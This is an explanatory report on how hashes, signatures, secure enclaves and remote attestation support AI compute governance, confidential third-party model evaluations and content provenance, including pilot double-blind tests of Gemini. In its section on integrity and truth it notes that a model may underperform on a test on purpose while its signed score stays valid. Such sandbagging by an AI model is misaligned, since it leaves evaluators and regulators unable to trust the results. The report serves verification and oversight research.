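# Shared cryptographic and hardware components in AI compute governance, model evaluation and content provenance

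## What the three fields need to prove, and the basic cryptography

Compute governance, third-party evaluation and content provenance are ways to let people check claims about artificial intelligence without taking the claimant's word. Compute governance means setting rules on AI that apply through the chips and data centres that train and run it, and checking that the rules are followed. Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by someone other than its developer. Content provenance is a checkable record of how a picture, video, sound or text was made and later changed.

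The three fields serve different people, including treaty negotiators, auditors and newspaper readers, but their engineers use much the same components: short fingerprints of data, signing keys with certificates, chips that shield data from the machine's owner, proofs that reveal nothing beyond their conclusion, and public logs that nobody can alter without detection. One signed report from a chip might serve both an arms-control inspector and a safety tester, and fixing a flaw in a shared component would benefit every user. But an unfixed flaw or a stolen key could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. The question is whether the benefits of sharing components outweigh the risk that the systems fail together.

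### Three claims

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

In compute governance, a typical claim is that a data centre ran only the workloads (such as training runs or answering users' requests) that its operator declared. The prover is the operator or its government, and the verifier is another government or an outside body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives three reasons why computing power is a promising place to start: advanced AI needs a lot of it, large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

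Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) make the claim concrete in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Taps on every wire between the data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all traffic and send only the fingerprints to the verifier. The verifier could later pick any fingerprint and demand the matching data, which would go to a separate secured facility for checking so that the verifier never reads it directly. The design exists only on paper, and its inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

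The prover in this case wants to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), its code and its users' messages. Armed forces may also want to hide where their chips are. The verifier may want to keep its compliance tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this tradeoff between transparency and security in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. They plan for a state that will break the rules whenever it can get away with it.

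Third-party evaluation needs to prove a narrower claim, that a particular model got a particular score on a test its developer never saw. The developer and the tester make this claim together, and regulators, customers and the public rely on it. Testers keep their questions secret because a developer who has them may train the model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score would then measure memory. Developers keep their weights and code on their own machines because they fear theft. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested on part of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that shields data from the machine's operator, so neither organisation had to reveal its secrets to the other.

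Either the tester or the company might cheat. A test program could try to extract the model's weights during an evaluation, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting it output very little, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". A company could pass the test with one model and then serve a cheaper one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that customers who reach a model only through an opaque online service cannot tell which version answers them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one signed statement to tie the score to fingerprints of the model, test code and test data, and lets users check that later replies come from the tested model.

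One example of a content provenance claim is that a photograph came from a particular camera. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, publishes a format for such claims called Content Credentials. The camera makes the claim when it signs the picture, and anyone may check it, perhaps years later and without contacting the photographer. A public verifier has no secrets to protect, but the prover has to guard the camera's signing key and may also want to withhold personal details. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification strongly encourages toolmakers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included. The cheat is a forger who wants to pass off a fabricated picture as a camera original.

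### The building blocks

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. SHA-256, a widely deployed hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. A model file of many gigabytes also gets a 64-character hash. Since there are far more possible files than possible hashes, some files must share one. Security depends on nobody being able to find such a pair.

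A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. Suppose a tester publishes the hash of a question file in March and runs the test in May. If the developer complains in June that the questions changed after the model's answers came in, the tester can show the file to a referee, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that nobody can later produce different data that matches it.

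A hash on its own hides a message only if nobody can guess the message. If the secret is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a reader can hash all 101 possibilities and look for the match. The usual remedy is to hash the message *m* together with a long random number *r* and publish the result, H(*m*, *r*), where H is the hash function. The publisher later reveals both *m* and *r*.

Commitments also make spot checks powerful. If a prover has committed to a great many records and has misreported a fraction *p* of them, a verifier who opens *k* of them at random finds at least one false record with probability

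1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however many records there are. They would catch misreporting of 0.01% only about 27% of the time, so the method is better at detecting large violations than small ones.

A public-key signature shows who made a commitment, which the commitment alone does not. The signer has two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. A camera can sign the hash of a photograph with the private key, and anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that photograph. If even one pixel changes, the hash changes and the check fails. Under the usual standard of security, even an attacker who has collected many signed messages should find it infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new message.

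A verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement of whom or what a public key belongs to, signed by a body called a certificate authority. The authority's own key needs vouching for too, so certificates form a chain. For a photograph, a simple chain might run from the picture to the camera's key, then to the authority that certified that key, and then to a trust list, the published list of authorities that verifiers agree to accept. C2PA (2025) adopted X.509 certificates, which web browsers and signed PDF files also use, but keeps its own trust list. In the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference design from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for checking distant machines, a verifier that relies on certificates has to validate the whole chain and check that no issuer has revoked, or withdrawn, a link in it.

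Every chain ends at a key or component called the root of trust, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its *roots of trust* glossary entry as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". For a photograph, the root of trust is an authority on the trust list. For a signed report from an AI chip, it is a private key embedded in the chip, which in practice means trusting the company that made the hardware. Anyone who relies on Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, for example, has to trust Amazon's cloud business. Cankaya and colleagues try to base the root of trust on physics instead. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the prover watch every hash on its way to the verifier, so the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trust.

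A report with a valid signature can also be out of date. Say a server proves on Monday that it is running approved software, and its operator replaces the software on Tuesday. On Wednesday the operator could send Monday's signed report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the machine must include it in what it signs. Monday's report doesn't contain Wednesday's nonce, so the verifier would reject it. According to the IETF document, a matching nonce shows only that the signing happened after the verifier chose the number. The facts in the report may be older, because a machine can record them at start-up and sign them much later.

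A nonce proves that a signature was made no earlier than the verifier's request, but cameras cannot easily use one because no verifier is making a request when a photo is taken. C2PA instead relies on time stamps, which are signed statements from an outside authority that a particular file existed at a particular moment. A time stamp proves only that the file was made no later than that moment.

### Integrity, truth and completeness

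A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, is true if it was accurate when it was made, and is complete if nothing is missing. A record with integrity can still mislead because it may be false or incomplete.

| Claim | Integrity | Truth | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre ran only declared workloads | Do the files match the hashes from the taps? | Did the chips do the work that the files describe? | Did any traffic bypass the taps, or any chips run elsewhere? |
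| The model got this score on an unseen test | Is this the score that the test program signed? | Does the score reflect what the model can do? | Does the developer have other models that nobody tested? |
| The photograph came from this camera | Do the pixels match the signed hash? | Did the scene happen as it appears? | Does the record list every later edit? |

Cryptography secures integrity far better than the other two properties because the verifier can have both pieces of data needed to check it, the file and the signed hash. No calculation on a file can show whether it matches the scene in front of the lens, or whether there is a second file that nobody handed over.

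Even integrity depends on keeping the signing keys secure. Anyone who steals a chip's signing key, or corrupts the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence that passes every check. Editing software is another weak spot. Cropping a photograph breaks the camera's signature, so the editing program has to sign the new version. Balan and colleagues warn that a forger who compromised such a program could sign any image.

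C2PA states that its credentials establish that a record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list, but not whether the record is "true". A photograph of a staged scene, taken with a properly working camera, still carries a valid signature. Data centres allow a better test, because a verifier can have a sample of the declared work run again and compare the results. The comparison is inexact because AI computations do not always give identical outputs from identical inputs, and a cheat can exploit this variation. Truth is harder to establish in model evaluation, because a model may underperform in a test on purpose and the signature on its score will still be valid. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for looking inside advanced models inadequate for reliably verifying their inner workings to other parties.

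Completeness is harder still to prove, because it is a claim that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to supply a great deal of evidence of many kinds to prove that it lacks one. The wiretap design covers only the traffic that passes through the taps, so somebody must also guard the building against hidden transmitters, which get easier to conceal as electronics shrink. An undeclared job could still run inside, but the design aims to stop its results from leaving through the tapped wires. It does not cover a second, secret data centre. Evaluators have a similar problem, since even perfect tests are no use on a model that the verifier does not know about. Incomplete records are routine for photographs, because Content Credentials are voluntary and C2PA accepts that people may modify a file without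 updating its record. A missing record is therefore poor evidence of forgery.

Counting helps in compute governance because chips are physical and finite, whereas there is no known total of photographs to count against. The more of a known stock of chips the declared work accounts for, the less capacity remains for anything else, though secret chip production would make the count unreliable. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accuracy and completeness as separate goals, and divide completeness into detecting undeclared work in known data centres and detecting undeclared data centres. A prover who wants to hide a violation will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so they estimate that the whole regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance on that route. If that route is a hidden data centre, better signatures in the declared ones will not raise the overall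 chance.

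## Secure enclaves and their use in outside tests of AI models

Encryption can protect a file in storage or on its way across a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. On a rented cloud server this includes the cloud company, because its hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among customers, can access every customer's memory. A secure enclave blocks that access, so a developer and a tester who both have secrets can use a machine whose memory neither of them can read.

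### How an enclave works

The processor sets aside memory for the enclave and blocks the hypervisor, the main operating system and other programs from reading it. Someone with physical access could still copy the contents of the memory chips, so the processor also encrypts the data stored there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in current Intel and AMD processors. Each enclave gets its own key, which the processor destroys when the enclave stops. A circuit in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt it coming back, so the data is readable only inside the processor.

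Data going to a disk or a network card has to leave the protected memory. Software inside the enclave first encrypts the data, then puts it in an unprotected staging area, where the device can read it.

An enclave's protections help users only if they can tell which program is running inside it. The chip therefore computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and puts it in a signed report. In remote attestation, a distant user checks that report before sending anything secret.

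Early enclaves, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), shielded one program at a time. SGX reached the market in 2015, and its tight memory limits made it hard to run AI models inside. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. This confidential virtual machine can hold an operating system and all its programs, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes.

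A larger enclave also has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In a confidential virtual machine, this includes the firmware, operating system and start-up programs as well as the application. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of a remote-login service left running by mistake, which an administrator could use to enter the enclave and change the code after the chip had signed its report. Engineers therefore strip down the operating system, removing remote login and even support for a keyboard, mouse and screen.

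### Graphics processors

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA extended enclaves to GPUs in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), and its H100 belongs to the first GPU family to offer them. To form an enclave, an H100 must work with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The two agree on secret keys when they start up, then encrypt the commands and data they exchange. The GPU decrypts what it receives because it can calculate only with readable data.

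On an H100, the model's weights and the user's prompts sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind a hardware barrier that blocks outside access. Accounts of NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Blackwell as encrypting this memory, but at the time no cloud company offered a Blackwell enclave for researchers to test. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights on both generations as unencrypted behind access controls, and explains that encrypting the memory would slow every calculation too much.

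The answer matters mainly if an attacker can open the chip's packaging and probe inside. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security claims exclude such attacks, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A tester using a commercial cloud can probably accept that exclusion. An arms-control inspector has more reason to worry, because the other side may be a government with many engineers and thousands of these chips in its own buildings.

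Models too large for one GPU have to run on several. The H100 does not protect the fast links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that secure traffic therefore has to go through the main processor. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much confidential computing slows a server with eight Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they tested carefully, running the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering prompts and 10–13% in training. With standard software settings, the loss could be 30–40%.

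Much of that gap comes from how many separate commands the main processor sends to the GPU. With protection on, the time to send one command rises from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In an artificial test that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands, the slowdown fell to 4%. They did not measure start-up time or the connections between separate servers that the largest models would need.

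### What an enclave leaves exposed

The machine's operator can still switch it off, see when an enclave is busy, and see how much encrypted traffic goes in and out. These patterns can reveal something about the work inside, so NVIDIA restricts precise timers and performance-recording tools in protected mode. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs in large clusters might reveal secrets about a model, and they leave the problem to future research.

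An enclave does not protect against the program it runs. If the approved software copies a tester's prompts to an outside address, the hardware will shield the copying too. Even a well-designed program reveals something through its results. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users of their design might still be able to extract parts of a model from its answers.

Users also have to trust the manufacturer. Gu and colleagues found most of NVIDIA's system closed to inspection and had to work out what its security processors do from intercepted messages and the company's patents. Researchers have also found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and any of these flaws could undermine a GPU that depends on those machines.

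### The problem of mutual secrecy

Without an enclave, one side in an outside test must take a risk. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's online service, the developer sees them. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, it may lose an asset that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an estimate cited in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025). The paper defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

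Developers guard a model's internal design, its training methods and the details of its safety measures, as well as its weights. Details of the safety measures could help people get around those measures. Besides their questions, evaluators may want to hide how they score answers, because a developer who knew the scoring method could build a model to satisfy it. Some questions are dangerous in themselves. For example, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may contain material that a government wants to keep secret.

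The usual compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to record the questions. *Double Blind Evals* notes that such promises have long kept prompts confidential but may not prevent accidents. It cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. Evaluators sometimes respond by holding back their best questions. Bucknall and colleagues say worry about leaks is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and never on the fully hidden set.

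MedPerf, a testing platform from the benchmarking group MLCommons, now runs medical AI models inside enclaves on Google's cloud. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that this exposes neither hospitals' patient records nor the model's code.

### An enclave evaluation, step by step

An enclave that shields one customer from a cloud company does not automatically shield two customers from each other. *Double Blind Evals* explains the extra step with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts the program in an enclave. Both check the signed report to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program before they send their balances.

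A model evaluation can follow the same plan:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test, and on which results may leave the enclave and who will receive them. They may swap a dummy model and invented questions so that each can write code that works with the other's.
2. Each side reads the code that will run and approves it.
3. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, and the chip includes the public key in its signed report. Both sides check the report against the software they approved.
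4. The developer encrypts the weights with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key. The evaluator does the same with the questions. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so no other program can unlock either file.
5. The enclave decrypts both files in its protected memory and runs the test.
6. The agreed results go to the agreed recipients. The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears.

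The order varies a little. With PySyft, the open-source software used in the 2024 and 2026 trials, both sides upload their material before giving final approval, but the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

Developers often keep their code secret because it reveals how the model works, which makes it awkward for the other side to read. The 2026 design lets either side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be sure that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, but not that it produces the same answers the developer's customers would get.

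### Three trials

In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, ran the first of the trials, a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's questions, so neither organisation risked a real secret. The enclave combined an H100 with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud.

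Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues concluded that the time people spent reaching agreement mattered more than computing speed. Participants asked for something simpler to check, like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. In the pilot, the researcher running the test could see the model's internal design, which a company with a secret design would not have accepted.

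**Attestable Audits** (2025) describes a prototype that ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, and compressed it to fit in the enclave by storing its weights at lower precision. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model handles.

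| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price | Knowledge questions right | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about a tenth slower in the enclave than on the same number of unprotected cores. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because part of the machine has to stay outside it, so the researchers had to rent a bigger machine. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but based on the prices it lists, that is the ratio for the unprotected four-core machine, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

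Those figures reflect the lack of a GPU more than the use of an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a protected GPU might cut the overhead to about fivefold, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it could be far lower. The scores support the same interpretation. Scores inside the enclave were close to those on ordinary processors, and the researchers attribute the small differences to randomness in word selection. The uncompressed model on the GPU did noticeably better on knowledge questions.

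In August 2026 Google let outsiders test a private model with private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes them as the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

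The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent non-profit, first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts to see whether the same model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

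AVERI's test ran on Google's cloud in an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. The technical report gives no scores. It puts the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure taken from NVIDIA's 2023 material rather than measured in the test. As in 2024, the slowest part was human work, this time legal agreements and code review.

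The technical report is more cautious than the announcement about how much the two sides could check. Gemini's software used private Google operations that the engineers could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only listed operations. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. They therefore cannot confirm for themselves that the software in the enclave came from that source. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

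The tests protect better against accidents than against deliberate cheating. A Google engineer probably could not have come across AVERI's prompts in a log by accident and added them to the next model's training data. But AVERI still had to trust Google, because Google supplied the model, some of the hidden code, the cloud and the service that checked the enclave.

Model size is another limit. The Gemini model had to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while *Double Blind Evals* expects the largest models to need clusters of protected machines. All three trials also involved only sending prompts and collecting answers. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators can learn more if they can examine a model's internal calculations, or test a version without safety training to see what it can do.

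The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They plan to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and to use the results in voluntary standards.

### What a signed result proves

If the enclave works perfectly and both sides can check all its software, the questions stay secret and the evaluator can reuse them. A signed result like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' design then ties the score to one model.

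The test itself may still be poor. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts, which are clearer than what real users type, and the results vary considerably because any set of prompts is a small sample of what people might ask. Secrecy can make a weak test harder to spot, because researchers can search a public benchmark for wrong answers and badly worded questions but can do little to check a hidden one.

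A developer can also choose which results to publish. *Double Blind Evals* cites research finding that one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, and published the best. If those tests had been run in an enclave, each result would have had a valid signature, but the developer could still have published only one. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave record each result in a public log, which would make an unfavourable score harder to hide.

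A developer could still serve customers a different model from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues see a motive for this, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. A test enclave that shuts down after the evaluation, like the one in the 2026 design, cannot detect a later swap.

To close this gap, Schnabl and colleagues also run the deployed model in an enclave. Before the service starts, the enclave fetches the signed audit result from the public log. It hashes the model the developer has loaded, compares the hash with the one in the audit and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer could take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

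The design has an exception for models too large to test in an enclave. A developer may have a compressed version audited and then deploy the original, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from it. But the compressed Llama got fewer knowledge questions right than the uncompressed one. The researchers attribute the gap to the lower precision and to a difference in how much text each version could process at once. A regulator who tested only the compressed version could therefore underestimate the original's dangerous knowledge.

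Attesting a deployed model requires running the whole service in enclaves continuously, which is a much bigger commitment than a single test. Large companies have begun to do this for privacy. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's customers, on Google's confidential-computing systems.

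## Remote attestation and its use in rules on computing power

A tester who uses an enclave checks a signed report from the chip before handing over secret questions. An arms-control inspector could ask for the same kind of report to find out what a data centre is running. The inspector's job is harder because it requires knowing about every chip in the building, not just one enclave that both sides agreed to start, and may involve a government that wants to hide something.

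### From power-on to a signed report

A computer starts up in stages, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes. Code built permanently into the processor runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware then loads the bootloader, a small program that loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel runs the applications. Each stage controls the machine before the next one starts, so an altered early stage could tamper with everything after it.

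Measured boot keeps a record of this sequence. Before each new stage takes over, the machine hashes it and adds the hash to a measurement register, a small store on the chip that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add an entry, the chip combines it with the register's present value and hashes the two together:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the hashes *a*, *b* and *c*. The register ends at H(H(H(0, *a*), *b*), *c*). Altering the bootloader would change *b* and therefore the final value. Loading the same three pieces in a different order would change the final value too. A malicious kernel could add more entries once running, but it could not return the register to the value a legitimate kernel would have left, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

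With measured boot alone, altered software still runs but leaves a trace. A separate feature called secure boot stops it from running by blocking any stage that lacks a valid signature.

To read the register remotely, a verifier sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents an old report from passing as a new one. The chip puts the nonce in a report with the measurements and its hardware and firmware version numbers, then signs the report with an attestation key.

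The verifier still has to connect the attestation key to a real chip. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip at the factory, and this key certifies the attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate authority certifies the chip's identity, so the verifier can trace the report to the attestation key, then to the chip, and then to the manufacturer.

### Checking the report

The verifier confirms that the nonce matches, that each signature in the chain is valid and that the manufacturer has revoked none of the certificates. It also checks the firmware version numbers. Once the manufacturer has fixed a flaw in the firmware, the verifier should stop trusting machines that still run the old version, even though their signatures remain valid. Finally, it compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

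The publisher of the main software supplies its expected values, and the chip maker usually supplies those for firmware. NVIDIA (2025) lists three attestation services in its terms for researchers and developers: one supplies the expected firmware measurements, one reports revoked certificates, and one carries out remote attestation. An inspector who used all three would be trusting NVIDIA to certify the chip, define its correct state and judge whether it was in that state.

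A matching hash is useful only if the inspector knows what the software with that hash does. The most convincing way to find out is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system this way in Google's 2026 evaluation. A common substitute is to have an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, compile the program and sign a statement of which source code it used. The inspector then has to trust the build service.

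The manufacturer's keys are harder to replace. A thief who had one could forge reports without the chip, and Gloria Z thinks the hardest part of the hardware to accept is the need to trust the companies that make and certify these keys. A US regulator checking a US company might be comfortable relying on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but in an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would rely on keys that American companies had made and certified. Requiring keys from several parties would spread the trust. Another possibility is to derive each chip's key from tiny random differences in its circuits, so that no company has to install it.

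### Processors with attached accelerators

A GPU runs its own firmware, which the main processor's measurements do not cover. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has a separate identity and attestation key, and a component on the chip measures its firmware. An AI workload that uses both the main processor and a GPU needs an attestation report from each.

The verifier needs evidence that this GPU is working for this virtual machine, because two valid reports could come from chips in different buildings. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, provides this evidence with a small boot program that runs before anything else in the virtual machine. The main processor measures this program at launch, along with a command line that fixes the contents of a configuration file. The boot program then requests a report from each GPU, enforces the rules in the configuration file and adds the results to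 the report that the main processor signs.

The verifier can check the combined report in order. The main processor's signature shows that the approved boot program started. That program is known to check the GPUs, so the verifier can believe the results it records.

### Three proposed uses

Policy researchers have proposed using attestation to show which workload ran, where a chip is, and whether a limit or licence is in force.

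**Workloads.** A developer could use attestation to show a regulator that it ran a particular safety test, left a forbidden dataset out of training or stayed below a limit on computing power, all without revealing the model. Ansari (2026) lists these as possible uses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware.

For models already in use, Gloria Z suggests writing the rules into the software that answers users. An approved version might pass every request through a safety filter, check users' permissions and log the computing power it used. An auditor would then ask for an attestation report, much as a privacy-conscious customer's app already does, without needing to read anyone's messages. The same method could let an outside body check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

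The log might record that a server used model *M* on data *X* at a certain time and produced output *Y*, with hashes in place of the model, data and output. Auditors would have to confirm that the entries were accurate, that the work followed the rules and that nothing was missing. Attestation helps most with accuracy and rule-following, because approved software writes the log.

**Location.** A chip can help show where it is by answering a challenge quickly. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

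*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A reply in 20 milliseconds allows up to 3,000 kilometres, which includes Hong Kong. The slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because congested networks and slow equipment also cause delays. An operator can make a chip look more distant than it is but cannot make it look closer.

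Brass and Aarne, whose proposal Ansari reviews, call for several dozen landmarks and estimate that setting them up and running them would cost under $1 million over several years. The method is harder to fool than satellite positioning, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the chip's location. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify protecting this key as the main security problem. They also note that inspectors could count chips and install security cameras right away if governments let them in.

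In a design by Petrie, also covered in Ansari's review, the chip itself checks licences for computing. It produces a nonce, and a regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of computing. Security circuits on the chip verify the signature with a public key built into the hardware, then add the licensed amount to an allowance. Each authorised computation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the circuits disable part of the chip. The nonce prevents the operator from using the same licence twice.

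Petrie would scatter thousands of these circuits across the chip so that disabling one would achieve little. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this estimate is too low, because payment cards and similar devices need extra circuitry to keep their secrets from leaking.

A gentler scheme would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal speed. There is a commercial precedent in Intel's processors, some of which have features that customers can pay to unlock. The political problem is who issues the licences, because a government that can withhold them can shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects many states to refuse to accept this. Requiring approval from several governments would spread that power, but nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one of the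 governments fails to respond.

### What ships today and what needs research

Ansari published two feasibility studies in 2026. The April study covers hardware, and the September study, *Beyond Training*, covers inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Both use the same four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. *Beyond Training* puts "near-term" at roughly two to three years and "requires research and development" at five to ten.

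| Use | Rating | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting the software that answers requests | Near-term | Enclaves that customers can rent | Reports from the major AI providers' ordinary services |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research | Academic designs | A production version |
| Attesting a training run | Requires research | Enclaves on individual servers | Protection across a large cluster |
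| Locating a chip by response time | Near-term in software | Suitable security features on the H100 | A network of landmarks |
| Locating a chip despite strong physical tampering | Requires research | Designs | Tamper-resistant hardware |
| Counting a chip's operations | Requires research | Counters for finding faults | Counters that the operator cannot manipulate |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires research | Circuit designs | Working governance hardware |

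The rating for inference looks cautious given what companies already offer. The September study found that none of the services it examined from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered attested inference through its ordinary API. But Apple, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, which the study did not cover, already use confidential virtual machines to keep users' requests private. The technology for attesting a deployed model therefore exists in privacy products, but not yet in a system for regulators.

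The rating for training is based partly on an older report that GPU enclaves could not cover more than one GPU. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight Blackwell chips show that enclaves can now cover multiple GPUs within a single server, but a frontier training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips.

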